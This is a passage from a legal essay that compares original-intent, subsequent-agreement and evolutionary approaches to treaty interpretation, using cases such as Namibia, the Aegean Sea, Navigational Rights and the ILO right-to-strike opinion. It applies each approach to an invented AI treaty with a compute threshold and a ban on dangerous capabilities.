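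The definition of the continental shelf had also changed since 1960, but here the arbitrators applied the modern one. The law of 1960 had measured the shelf both by the line where the water reaches a depth of 200 metres and by how far out states could exploit the seabed. The second measure depended on technology, so the shelf's outer limit could move further out as drilling improved. Because the concept already allowed for this in 1960, the agreement divided the whole shelf as modern law defined it.

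Preparatory work played a modest part in the case. Guinea-Bissau objected that no line on a globe is straight, so the agreement was too inexact to apply. The agreement could have meant either of two kinds of line, which would be several kilometres apart 200 miles from the coast. The arbitrators reasoned that only a line with a constant compass bearing runs "at 240°" along its whole length. A sketch in the negotiating papers also showed such a line.

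Lawyers could cite this award on either side of an argument about AI. If a treaty listed only help with biological weapons and help with chemical weapons, autonomous cyberattack would resemble the economic zone, because it would be a new item missing from a closed list. The phrase "dangerous capabilities" looks more like the continental shelf, a category that existed at signing and whose reach depends on technology.

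### What drafters expected and the rule they meant to lay down

"Intent" can mean the cases that drafters expected a term to cover, or the rule they meant readers to apply, including to cases nobody had thought of. Suppose a 1900 law bans "poisonous" food colourings, and its drafters had lead and arsenic in mind. If chemists later discover that another dye is toxic, the drafters' rule bans it too, even though they didn't expect it to, and the meaning of "poisonous" hasn't changed. The same rule would permit a colouring they had worried about if it turned out to be harmless.

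The continental shelf ruling followed the intended rule. Nobody in 1960 could have listed the parts of the seabed that later technology would open up, but the agreement still applied to them. Applying the agreement to the economic zone would have required a different rule, one that divided all maritime areas instead of the three the agreement named.

In the invented treaty, the two kinds of intent can give different answers to all three questions.

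| Question | What the drafters expected to cover | The rule they meant to lay down |
|---|---|---|
| Does Clause B cover autonomous cyberattack? | No. The record discusses only biological and chemical weapons. | Yes, if the rule is against any capability that could cause severe harm. |
| Does a capability stop being "dangerous" once it is freely available? | No. They expected the ban to cover models that help make biological weapons. | Yes, if the rule is against deployments that add to the danger. |
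| Can Clause A reach a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP? | Perhaps, if they expected the clause to stop every model this capable. | No. The rule is a number, and the run is below it. |

**Cyberattack.** An interpreter following the Morocco judgment would look at how comparable documents used the phrase around January 2025. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments including the United States and China named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. This favours reading the rule to cover cyberattack. A government that wants the model deployed could reply that negotiators who talked only about weapons of mass destruction meant to ban only help with those.

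Relying on an intended rule is weak in that each side can state the rule as broadly or narrowly as suits it. The broader version seems better here because the text doesn't mention weapons, and the drafters could have limited the rule to weapons in a few words. The narrower version would be much stronger if there were a record of one government refusing limits on cyber capabilities.

**Free availability.** Everyone agrees that the drafters expected Clause B to cover substantial help with biological weapons, so if their expectations decide the matter, the second model remains banned. The rule they intended is less certain. If they wanted to prevent deployments that make the world more dangerous, a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download would be allowed. But the clause bans models "with" dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the ban depends on what the model can do,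 not on what else is available online.

Even if the drafters intended a comparison, they may have meant one with the help available in January 2025. The rule would then be about added danger relative to that original baseline, and the model would still be illegal. The government that wants to deploy the model needs evidence that the drafters meant the baseline to move.

The negotiators may have settled on 10^24 FLOP because it caught the models that worried them, and a smaller run has now produced a model that is just as capable. The rule they intended therefore covers less than they expected. But they chose to express the limit in FLOP, perhaps for certainty, and they knew that training methods improve. An interpreter who replaced their number with its present-day equivalent would be following their hopes for the clause instead of the rule they intended. That rule would still ban a badly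 designed run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, however weak the resulting model.

The consent argument favours the intended rule because the governments signed the clauses, not a list of every system they imagined while negotiating. The negotiators' expectations about those systems are still useful evidence of what the rule was, particularly if all of them shared those expectations.

### Thin records, late joiners and the priority of the text

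An interpreter can apply contemporaneity without knowing what each delegation had in mind. Attempts to reconstruct that would often fail, because governments keep many negotiating records secret and the ones they release may omit important conversations. In the passage on "dispute", the ICJ relied on other treaties and on the state of Moroccan law, and cited no record of the negotiations of 1787 or 1836. A future interpreter of an AI treaty could similarly use company policies, test reports and government statements published around the signing date. A private note by one delegation proves little anyway, because only the parties' shared intention counts.

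Published usage is a less reliable guide to the meaning of AI terms than it was to the word at issue in the Morocco case. The judges could use treaties from 1631 to 1801 as evidence of what that word meant in 1787 and 1836 because its meaning changed slowly. The meanings of AI terms can shift within a year. And while usage may show that "dangerous capabilities" normally included cyberattack in January 2025, it can't explain why these negotiators never mentioned cyberattack.

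States that join later raise a different problem, because they had no part in forming the original intention. Guinea-Bissau was in roughly this position after independence. In its later application to the International Court of Justice, it said that the 1960 agreement had been "brought to its notice" and that it had generally rejected the agreements made by the colonial power. It had already argued over the agreement's meaning before an arbitral tribunal whose two-member majority included André Gros. He had been head of legal affairs at the French foreign ministry when France negotiated the agreement, according to the case note *Arbitral Award of 31 July 1989 (Guinea-Bissau v. Senegal)* (1992).

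Yet contemporaneity also protected Guinea-Bissau. The arbitrators held that the colonial powers' agreement bound it, but refused to extend the agreed line to a zone that those powers had never discussed. A state that joins an AI treaty voluntarily has a weaker complaint, because it can study the text and ask for the negotiating record before it accepts. But it cannot consent to understandings that the founders keep from it, so an interpreter should disregard those understandings when applying the treaty to that state. Interpreting the treaty for each state by what its terms meant when that state joined would be worse, because the same clause would then impose different limits on different parties.

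The Vienna rules create more difficulty for expected coverage than for the intended rule, because they put the text first and expectations are mostly found in the preparatory work. Wolters Kluwer's *Celebrating 50 Years of the VCLT* argues that investment tribunals understand contemporaneity differently from other international courts, and calls the principle a "Trojan horse" for subjective interpretation. The worry is that a rule about what words meant could be used to bring in what the parties privately wanted. Fitzmaurice's wording answers this worry because it refers to linguistic usage, which anyone can check.

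A dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, which Thirlway discusses, shows how far a court may go in preferring the text. The two states had signed minutes of a meeting in Doha about taking their territorial dispute to the ICJ. An earlier draft had plainly allowed either state to bring the case alone. At Bahrain's request, they replaced those words with an Arabic expression that one translation gives as "the two parties". When Qatar then brought the case alone, Bahrain pointed to the change. The court found the drafts inconclusive and kept to its own reading of the final words, which favoured Qatar. Vice-President Schwebel dissented strongly, and Thirlway finds the decision puzzling, because a party that insists on deleting clear words must have had a reason.

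The decision should worry a government that relies on negotiating history. Even if it had persuaded the other governments to strike "cyberattack" from a draft of Clause B, a court that followed the Qatar decision might still read "dangerous capabilities" to include cyberattack. An express exclusion in the text would have been safer.

A fixed meaning can also leave the main dispute unresolved. Judge Oda of the ICJ wrote in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Oda* that the real issue between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal was the boundary of their economic zones, which the 1989 arbitral award left undecided. The tribunal's president, Julio Barberis, voted for the award but said he would have preferred an answer that let the arbitrators draw that boundary too. Guinea-Bissau asked the ICJ to declare the award void. The court upheld it in 1991 and, according to Sovereign Limits' *Guinea-Bissau–Senegal*,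 recommended that the two states settle the rest as quickly as possible. According to a later court order on WorldCourts, they signed an agreement in October 1993 to exploit a maritime zone jointly.

Defenders of original intent can call this a success, because the two states filled the gap by consent, without having a boundary imposed on them. But they took more than four years after the award to do so. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer working within a FLOP limit can do 81 times as much four years into a dispute as on the day it began.

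## The case for reading by what the present parties agree

Senegal and Guinea-Bissau filled the gap in their boundary agreement by negotiating a new arrangement. Governments can sometimes settle such a dispute with less effort by agreeing on what the existing text means. In the invented treaty, the three states could sign a one-page statement that "dangerous capabilities" includes the ability to break into computer networks without human help. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting Clause B afterwards would have to take the statement into account, whatever the negotiators had in mind in January 2025.

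### Why present agreement should count

The three states could agree to end the treaty tomorrow or replace it with a stricter one, so it would be odd if they could not also agree on what one phrase in it means. No state gives up anything this way without its consent.

The present parties also know more than the negotiators did. By late 2026 they have AISI's estimates, made after the signing, of how fast models are improving at cyberattack. Their agreement is also better evidence than a guess about what the negotiators intended. An interpreter can read the parties' statement and, if it is unclear, ask the governments that signed it. Original intent is harder to establish, because the interpreter has to work out why the negotiators never mentioned cyberattack and may have only a few incomplete files to go on.

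Georg Nolte, who led the International Law Commission's work on this subject, warned in *First report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2013) that as circumstances change, an old treaty may be "frozen" in a form that no longer serves its purpose, or may lose its basis in what the parties agreed. Reading a treaty by its original intent risks freezing it, while evolutionary interpretation risks departing from what the parties agreed. A new agreement between the parties avoids both risks, if they can reach one. Mr. Cissé, another member of the Commission, saw such agreements as proof that international law can adapt to the changing needs of states.

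Requiring the present parties' agreement also makes a flexible treaty less likely to deter governments from signing. In the earlier invented calculation, a one-in-four chance that somebody would later extend Clause B turned a gain of 5 into an expected loss of 1.25. If an extension needs the government's own agreement, the government can refuse any that would do it more harm than good, and signing is worth 5 again. This assumes that a later government judges the country's interests in the same way and is free to refuse. States that join late have the same power to refuse as the founders.

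### Opinions are not enough

Suppose the three foreign ministers say in separate interviews that autonomous cyberattack is dangerous. Their shared view of the danger is not an agreement about what Clause B means. One minister may be thinking of a domestic law, and another may want a new treaty because she believes the present one doesn't cover the problem. Article 31(3) refers to agreement between the parties, so an interpreter cannot survey the foreign ministries and apply the most common answer.

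Between 2008 and 2018, the International Law Commission drew up thirteen conclusions on how to recognise an agreement of this kind. The UN General Assembly annexed them to a resolution, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), and brought them to the attention of states. The conclusions are guidance, not a treaty, but the ICJ has since relied on them. They distinguish three kinds of evidence.

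| Evidence | What it requires | Possible example under Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Subsequent agreement, Article 31(3)(a) | An agreement between the parties, after the treaty's conclusion, on its meaning or application | All three governments sign a statement that the clause covers cyberattack |
| Subsequent practice, Article 31(3)(b) | Conduct in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement on its meaning | All three regulators refuse to license such models and cite the clause |
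| Other practice, Article 32 | Conduct by one or more parties in applying the treaty | Two regulators refuse licences and the third grants them |

The Commission calls the first two "authentic" means of interpretation because they come from the parties as a group. The third is only a supplementary means, like the drafting records.

For either of the first two, the parties need a common understanding that they "are aware of and accept". Three governments that reached the same view without telling one another would not qualify. But the agreement does not have to be legally binding. A joint communiqué could count even if no parliament had seen it, which makes this route quick but also easy to abuse.

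The parties must also have taken a position on what the treaty means. If the three governments asked their companies to hold back cyber-capable models for six months while diplomats talked, they would have made a practical arrangement and left the meaning of Clause B open. The Commission likewise excludes an agreement not to apply a treaty temporarily. A cautious government might therefore state in the agreement to pause that it takes no position on the clause, and an interpreter should accept that statement.

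Any organ of a state, including its courts and legislature, can produce relevant practice, but a company cannot. OpenAI's decision to label a model "Critical" in cybersecurity would not be subsequent practice, however closely governments followed it. The label could still help to explain what governments did, for example if all three regulators refused licences to models that carried it. Excluding company practice matters more for AI than for most subjects because private developers do much of the testing and coin many of the terms.

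Evidence that meets these criteria can still be weak. The Commission gives more weight to an agreement or practice that is clear and specific, and it also considers whether and how states have repeated a practice. A statement that the parties "will assess dangerous capabilities in the light of current developments" would settle almost nothing, but the parties could settle a good deal by naming the capability, the test and the conditions of the test, at least until the test stopped being useful.

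### When silence counts, and when a conference speaks for the parties

Most treaties have parties that stay silent on most questions. In the Commission's view, silence may amount to acceptance of a practice "when the circumstances call for some reaction". Suppose one of three governments formally notifies the other two that it reads Clause B to cover cyberattack, and asks for objections within six months. The second agrees. The third says nothing, even when the other two start refusing licences to its companies because of that reading. Its silence then looks like acceptance. It would not if the first government had only given a speech at a technology fair, because nobody could reasonably have expected a reply.

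The rule is stricter for committees of independent experts set up under a treaty. When such a committee announces its interpretation, an interpreter may not presume that a state has accepted it by staying silent. This protects small foreign ministries, which may not have anyone free to read every committee report.

The ICJ gave tacit acceptance great legal effect in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa, which was occupying the territory, argued that the Security Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for such a decision, and in ordinary English an abstention is not a concurring vote. The court replied that the Council had for many years consistently treated voluntary abstentions as no obstacle to adopting a resolution, and that the UN's members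 had generally accepted this. It added that the practice had continued unchanged after states amended Article 27 in 1965.

South Africa, itself a UN member, objected only after the practice had continued for more than two decades. The case suggests that a government should object early. It is a less certain guide to an AI treaty between three states, because the Charter also founded an organisation that had to keep working from day to day, and the court relied on general acceptance without examining each member's position.

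A conference of the parties, the regular meeting at which states review how a treaty is working, can produce agreement more directly. Under the Commission's conclusions, the legal effect of a conference's decision depends first on the treaty and the conference's own rules. Whatever procedure was used, the decision counts as a subsequent agreement only so far as it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties" about what the treaty means. States may adopt a text by consensus, with nobody objecting, because they regard it as one practical way among several to carry out the treaty, without agreeing on what the treaty means. If some parties are outvoted, as can happen under the chemical weapons treaty, there is clear reason to doubt that the parties agree.

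The ICJ considered decisions of this sort in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention lets a state authorise killing whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia sued Japan over a large research programme in the Southern Ocean. Australia and New Zealand relied on International Whaling Commission resolutions and guidelines that favoured non-lethal methods. The court observed that many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's. They were therefore neither a subsequent agreement nor practice establishing one.

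Japan lost the case anyway. The court compared the programme's design with its stated scientific aims and found that the killing was not "for purposes of" research. It also held that Japan had a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission and so should have given due regard to the commission's recommendations. Japan's refusal to support the resolutions had prevented a subsequent agreement, but it did not oblige the court to accept Japan's interpretation.

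### From 2°C to 1.5°C

The nearest precedent for changing a number in a treaty comes from climate law. Article 2 of the 2015 Paris Agreement sets the aim of keeping global warming well below 2°C compared with pre-industrial times, while "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C". A reader in 2015 would naturally have taken 2°C as the main goal and 1.5°C as a further effort.

Later conferences of the parties focused on the 1.5°C goal. In Glasgow in 2021, they recognised that climate change would do much less harm at 1.5°C than at 2°C and resolved "to pursue efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C". In 2023 they encouraged every party to submit emission targets "aligned with limiting global warming to 1.5°C" and based on current science.

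In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ held that later decisions by the parties to the Paris Agreement expressed their agreement in substance on how to interpret it, and so were subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The court concluded that 1.5°C was now "the parties' agreed primary temperature goal". In support, it cited Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, which ties emissions cuts to the best available science.

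Each party has to prepare a national climate plan that reflects its "highest possible ambition", which the Agreement does not define. Several governments had argued that they alone decided what to put in these plans. The court held that a plan must be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal, so the lower number makes the obligation more demanding.

A government that wanted to tighten a FLOP limit would certainly cite this opinion, but it should not rely on it heavily. The treaty contained both temperatures from the start, and the court only changed which came first. The temperature goal also applies to the parties as a whole, whereas a compute threshold specifies exactly which training runs each state must stop. Clause A has only one figure. If it had banned runs above 10^24 FLOP and also committed the parties to "pursue efforts" to stay below 10^23, a series of joint decisions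 built around the lower figure would be a close parallel.

The evidence of agreement was also weaker than the court's conclusion suggests. What the parties resolved at Glasgow nearly repeats the treaty's words about 1.5°C, and the court quoted no sentence in which they ranked the two temperatures. It inferred the ranking from the growing emphasis on the lower one. A government that joined the consensus in 2021 without meaning to change anything might reasonably feel it had agreed to more than it knew. Officials at an AI treaty's conference would have to read each draft decision with that risk in mind.

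### Drafting history and practice in the right-to-strike case

The International Labour Organization's 1948 convention on freedom of association (Convention No. 87) does not mention strikes. The ILO is a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers are all represented. For decades its supervisory bodies had interpreted the convention as protecting a right to strike. Employers disputed this, and in 2023 the ILO's governing body asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether the convention protects that right.

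In the resulting advisory opinion, *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Court of Justice held on 21 May 2026 that the convention protects the right to strike, but did not decide the right's precise content or limits. Advisory opinions are not binding, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026), 158 countries have ratified the convention and the ruling could affect labour standards and trade agreements around the world.

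The court began with the text. The convention gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and to defend their members' interests, and a strike can be such an activity. The convention does not expressly mention strikes, but that omission would exclude them only if the rest of the text, its context and its purpose supported that reading.

The court then looked for agreement in later practice and found none. In 1959 one of the supervisory bodies saw a "possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention, and by 1992 it was saying that the right to organise activities included strikes. A significant majority of the parties had accepted this, but a number had challenged it over the years, and four of the states that took part in the case (Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland) opposed it. The court held that such conflicting positions rule out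 an agreement under Article 31(3)(b), however large the majority.

The drafting history did not settle the question either. In 1947 an American trade union federation had proposed asking how far states protected the right to strike, but the UN resolution that started the work left strikes out. The ILO's secretariat later sent governments a questionnaire that asked only about strikes by public officials. In its summary of the answers, it wrote that several governments had said the proposed convention related to freedom of association "and not to the right to strike", and that their view seemed justified. An advocate of original intent could cite that sentence, but the court noted that most replies had concerned only public officials, and it found the drafters' intention on strikes in general unclear.

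Some participants had argued that ILO custom gives drafting records special importance because they show the views of employers and workers as well as governments. The court refused to give the records more weight than Article 32 does and, in its view, they supported no one's reading. It then considered the majority's practice, also as a supplementary means of interpretation, for which unanimity is unnecessary, and found that it confirmed the reading the court had already reached. So neither the drafting history nor the practice decided the case.

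The most debatable step came in between, when the court turned to the two UN human rights covenants of 1966 under Article 31(3)(c), which brings in other rules of international law. One of the covenants expressly protects the right to strike. Only eight parties to Convention No. 87 are outside that covenant, and seven are outside the other. The court took this overlap as a sign of the parties' common understanding. It then checked the four states that had joined neither covenant. Three had made statements to the ILO's bodies that were consistent with a right to strike, and for Saint Lucia the court considered it enough that nothing showed an objection.

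It is hard to see why open opposition defeated a common understanding under one paragraph of Article 31(3) but not under the next. The court answered that none of the four opponents had made a reservation to the covenant that excluded the right to strike as such. That shows they had accepted the right in another treaty, but not that they thought this one contained it, and they had argued in The Hague that it didn't.

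*The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?* (Pradhan, 2026) agrees with the outcome but argues that the court needed stronger reasoning that was consistent with the consent of states. Four of the fourteen judges dissented. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, Judge Tomka thought the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states had agreed, and Judge Xue called the ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation".

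A defender of the current-parties reading can accept much of this criticism. The court protected the requirement of agreement in the part of its opinion on practice, then weakened it by inferring agreement from another treaty. There is not yet a widely ratified treaty on AI from which a court could draw the same inference.

### The three questions, with and without an objector

If all three states in the invented treaty agree that Clause B covers autonomous cyberattacks, then it does, because its wording is broad enough to include them and nothing in the text excludes them. It no longer matters much that the negotiating record doesn't mention them. The governments should state when their reading takes effect, because an interpretation normally explains what a clause has meant all along. Without a date, a state that had already let a company deploy a model capable of such attacks might turn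 out to have been in breach.

If one state objects, there is no agreement under Article 31(3), and the practice of the other two is only supplementary evidence. The interpreter then goes back to the text and its purpose, as in the whaling and strike cases. Under the strike opinion's reasoning, a general phrase can cover something the drafters never named, so the wording of Clause B may well cover cyberattack despite the objection. The two willing states could also promise each other not to deploy these models, but that promise would bind only them.

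The three governments can decide whether it matters that a capability is already freely available. They can agree that a capability remains dangerous however many people already have it, or that a deployment is lawful if it adds nothing to what anyone can download. They can also fix a baseline, such as the help available online in January 2025. They might even apply one rule to biological weapons and another to cyberattack, if the wording allows it.

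This freedom is the most serious weakness of the current-parties reading in an AI treaty. All three governments may want to relax Clause B at the same time, because their companies are losing customers to a model that is already free. No party would object, although people in every country would bear the risk. An interpreter bound by original intent might still hold the governments to their first promise. Supporters of present agreement can correctly answer that the three governments could repeal the clause anyway, but a repeal would be far more visible.

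If one state objects to relaxing the rule, the others cannot claim an agreed exception, and the parties must again dispute whether the ban on models "with" dangerous capabilities depends on what else is available. A government that expects to win that dispute has little reason to compromise. Each side therefore bargains according to how it thinks an interpreter would decide without an agreement, so reading the treaty by what the present parties agree always requires a second method of interpretation to fall back on.

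The three states have less room to settle the case of the 5 × 10^23 FLOP run by agreement, though they can interpret the words around the number. Suppose the company follows its first run with another of 6 × 10^23 FLOP on the same model. Each run is below the limit, but together they total 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Clause A does not define a training run, so the parties could agree that successive runs on one model count as one. They could also agree on how to count operations at different levels of precision.

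The parties would find it much harder to present "10^24 FLOP" as meaning "10^24 FLOP or the equivalent at the efficiency of January 2025". They would need to agree on how fast efficiency improves, and researchers disagree widely about that. They would also be replacing a number, which looks more like amendment than interpretation even when everybody consents. If one of the three states objects, the single run remains lawful.

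### Will strong states dominate?

A powerful government could threaten to cut off a weaker one's supply of chips or access to models unless it accepts a new reading. It could also claim that a small state accepted the reading by staying silent, when that state may have had nobody who could judge a technical note about FLOP counts. Practice is also biased toward countries with leading AI companies, because they apply the treaty every week and the rest rarely do.

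The case law gives weaker states some protection. A clear objection prevents an agreement, and in the strike case objections from Costa Rica and Bangladesh did so, as did Japan's. Writing an objection takes far less expertise than negotiating a new treaty. A foreign ministry that doesn't understand a technical proposal can still reject it in writing. An interpreter can also refuse to count silence as acceptance where a state had no real chance to react.

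None of this helps a government that gives in to pressure and signs. But states faced the same pressure when they negotiated the treaty, so reading it by their original intent may preserve the bargain that stronger states obtained at the start. If anything, weaker states are in a better position later, because they are already parties and the others need their agreement.

Strong states are more likely to use their power to block a reading than to impose one. A treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China. Under the current-parties reading, an objection from either could prevent agreement that a new capability falls within the treaty. A small state's objection has the same legal effect, but the other parties could more easily go ahead without that state.

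## The case for terms drafted to evolve

An objection from the United States or China would matter less if the treaty's words already covered the new capability. Drafters who know they are regulating a fast-changing field can choose broad words and intend them to have whatever meaning they have when the treaty is applied. An interpreter who uses that current meaning is carrying out the original intention, and the governments do not have to agree again.

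On this view, a state owes only what it consented to, but it can consent to an obligation that changes over time, much as a tenant can agree to pay the market rent instead of a set sum. The difficulty is telling whether the parties agreed to a fixed or a changing obligation, because drafters seldom say. The ICJ developed its approach to this question mainly in three cases between 1971 and 2009.

### "Sacred trust", "territorial status" and "comercio"

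In its 1971 advisory opinion *Namibia (S.W. Africa)*, the ICJ accepted the Security Council's practice on abstentions. It also had to interpret Article 22 of the 1919 Covenant of the League of Nations, which let certain states govern former enemy colonies as "mandates" and described the well-being and development of the people living there as "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa, which held the mandate for Namibia, examined the negotiations in detail and argued that mandates of its type had been little different from annexation.

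The judges replied that South Africa relied too much on what some negotiators had wanted and too little on the text they produced. They agreed that an interpreter must start from the parties' intentions in 1919. But they held that ideas such as "well-being and development" were "by definition evolutionary", so the parties "must consequently be deemed to have accepted them as such". The judges therefore took account of fifty years of later law, including the UN Charter and a 1960 declaration on colonial independence. They concluded that the trust's ultimate objective was self-determination and independence.

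In this passage they cited no delegate who said in 1919 that the meaning of the words should evolve, but the text gives that idea some support. Article 22 applied to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", which implies that their position would change.

The next case was about the Aegean seabed, which Greece and Turkey both claimed. Greece relied on the General Act, a 1928 treaty under which states agreed to settle their disputes peacefully, in court if necessary. When Greece joined in 1931, it excluded disputes relating to its "territorial status". Turkey said the exclusion covered the seabed. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, Greece answered that the exclusion covered only some disputes about territorial status.

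In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the ICJ held that "territorial status" was a generic term for whatever general international law includes under that heading. The court presumed that the term was meant to follow changes in the law, especially because the General Act was so general and had no planned end. The exclusion therefore covered the continental shelf, a legal concept that did not exist in 1931, and the court could not hear the case. So an evolving term can also reduce what a treaty requires, here the duty to go to court. One of the judges was Waldock, who had put contemporaneity into his draft of the Vienna rules fourteen years earlier.

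The ICJ's *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009) turned this reasoning into a general presumption. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". The court decided that the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", not "with articles of trade" as Nicaragua claimed. Nicaragua also argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods in 1858, so the right did not extend to boats carrying passengers.

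The judges described two ways in which a later meaning can replace an earlier one. The parties' subsequent practice can depart from their original intent by tacit agreement. Alternatively, the parties may have intended from the start that a term's content could evolve, and then an interpreter who uses the present meaning is respecting their intention. The court presumes such an intention on two conditions:

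- The parties used generic terms, "necessarily having been aware" that the meaning was likely to evolve over time.
- The states concluded the treaty for a very long time, or it is "of continuing duration".

If both conditions hold, an interpreter must presume, "as a general rule", that the parties wanted the meaning of those terms to evolve. That phrase allows exceptions, but the judges did not explain what evidence would rebut the presumption. They also did not look for proof of what the negotiators knew in 1858. The word "necessarily" suggests that they inferred the negotiators' awareness from the choice of a generic term.

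The ICJ found that "comercio" was generic because it refers to a class of activity, and that the treaty was meant to last forever. The word's present meaning therefore applied, and Costa Rican boats could carry paying passengers, including tourists. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) reports the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's criticism of the judgment. He summed up the result as a meaning that is updated every time somebody applies the treaty.

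The present meaning still limited what the clause covered. Costa Rica had proposed a much wider sense of "comercio" from nineteenth-century dictionaries, covering any dealings between peoples. The judges rejected it because it would have brought nearly all navigation under the clause and left the words "for the purposes of commerce" with almost no effect. Police boats and free public services remained outside the clause.

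### Two judges who took other routes

Two members of the court agreed that Costa Rica could carry paying tourists but did not accept the presumption. *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov* (2009) found no evidence that the two states had intended the meaning of "comercio" to evolve. Skotnikov pointed out that a generic term in a perpetual treaty is consistent with a right whose content stays as it was at the signing. He also thought it unlikely that Nicaragua had meant to give Costa Rica a right that would keep growing at Nicaragua's expense. He concluded from an 1852 dictionary and other treaties of the period that "comercio" had meant trade in goods.

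He reached the same result through subsequent practice. Costa Rican companies had run tourist trips on the river for at least ten years. Nicaragua had never protested these trips and had applied its own regulations to them, and in 1994 the two countries' tourism ministers had signed an understanding on tourism along the river. Nicaragua had repeatedly objected to Costa Rican police boats, so it could have objected to the tourist trips too.

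In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* (2009), Guillaume doubted that the presumption applied and suggested that others might fit better, such as the presumption that states do not lightly limit their own sovereignty. But he thought the original meaning was already wide enough, since the drafters had probably meant to include paying passengers. In the mid-nineteenth century, boatmen on the San Juan charged to carry emigrants travelling from the east coast of the United States to California.

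The choice of route would matter in the next dispute. If a Costa Rican company started a new kind of paid service, such as flights by amphibious aircraft that land on the river, the majority would ask whether people now call it commerce. Skotnikov would ask whether Nicaragua had accepted it, and Guillaume would ask whether it belonged to the kind of activity the drafters had in mind. A government negotiating an AI treaty would want to know in advance which of these questions its rivals could raise.

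Guillaume also listed earlier decisions on each side.

| Term | Source of the term | Meaning applied |
|---|---|---|
| "Dispute" | American treaties with Morocco, 1787 and 1836 | Original |
| "Water-parting" | Boundary between Argentina and Chile | Original |
| "Centre of the main channel" | British–German treaty of 1890 | Original |
| Place names and other expressions | Boundary treaties between Eritrea and Ethiopia | Original |
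| "Mouth" of a river | Boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria | Original |
| "Sacred trust" | League of Nations Covenant, 1919 | Evolving |
| "Territorial status" | Greece's accession to the General Act, 1931 | Evolving |
| Environmental duties | Treaty of 1977 on dams on the Danube | Evolving |
| Belgium's right of transit | Belgian–Dutch treaty of 1839 | Evolving |

Four of the five terms with an original meaning help to locate a boundary, which neighbours need to stay fixed. The terms with an evolving meaning govern a continuing relationship. The fifth term with an original meaning, "dispute", fits neither this pattern nor the presumption, since it is about as generic as "commerce". A clause's function seems to predict whether a term's meaning evolves at least as well as the breadth of the wording does.

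*Static and Evolutive Treaty Interpretation* (Djeffal, 2016) examines how the ICJ and the European Court of Human Rights make this choice. It starts with the Vienna rules and reconstructs them by their function. Under such an approach, a court has no separate doctrine for old treaties and decides by weighing the text, its context, its purpose and any later agreement. The presumption is then one argument among several, which would explain why courts have not applied it to every generic term. This approach also makes their decisions harder to predict.

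### When science or technology changes

In December 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, applied similar reasoning to a new way of selling music. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to open certain services to foreign companies, including "sound recording distribution services". The United States complained that China was shutting foreign companies out of online music. China answered that in 2001 the phrase had meant distributing physical products such as CDs.

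In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*, the Appellate Body found both "sound recording" and "distribution" "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". It noted that WTO commitments have no end date. It added that if every term kept the meaning it had when a country joined, two countries could make identically worded promises and have different obligations. An AI treaty that admitted new members every year would have the same problem.

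Only eight years had passed since China joined, so the terms of even a recent treaty can evolve. The technological change was small, though, because people were already sharing and selling music over the internet in 2001.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines marine pollution without listing pollutants. The definition covers any substance or energy that humans introduce into the sea, directly or indirectly, and that causes harm or is likely to. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied it to greenhouse gas emissions, in an advisory opinion on climate change requested by a group of small island states. The sea absorbs carbon dioxide, which makes the water more acidic, and takes up much of the heat that greenhouse gases trap. The tribunal concluded that these emissions are marine pollution.

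The definition of pollution had not changed since 1982, and the tribunal did not need to presume that anyone wanted it to change. Scientists had learned more about what meets the definition. A defender of original intent can therefore easily accept the pollution opinion. In the Aegean case, by contrast, the law itself had come to include a new kind of right under "territorial status".

Belgium wanted to reopen and upgrade the Iron Rhine, an old railway across the Netherlands, under an 1839 treaty between the two countries. The arbitrators observed in 2005 that the dispute concerned new technical developments rather than a generic term, but they still preferred an evolving interpretation because it would keep the treaty effective. A government that wanted to tighten an old FLOP limit could cite this reasoning, since it does not depend on a generic term. But the arbitrators were adapting a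 right of transit to modern trains, which is a smaller step than replacing a number the parties had agreed on.

### The European "living instrument"

The European Court of Human Rights relies less on what the parties intended. *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978) concerned a fifteen-year-old boy whom a court on the Isle of Man had sentenced to be birched. The European Court called the European Convention on Human Rights "a living instrument" and interpreted it in the light of "present-day conditions". The penal standards that European states had come to share influenced its ruling that the punishment was degrading. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the Court added that the Convention's provisions could not be interpreted "solely in accordance with the intentions of their authors" from more than forty years before.

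Even the European Court of Human Rights has refused to extend the meaning of its Convention in some cases. In *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), it held that the Convention contains no right to divorce, partly because the drafters had deliberately left it out. Binder argues more broadly in *Change and the Law of Treaties* that a treaty's wording limits how far its meaning can evolve, even in human rights and environmental treaties.

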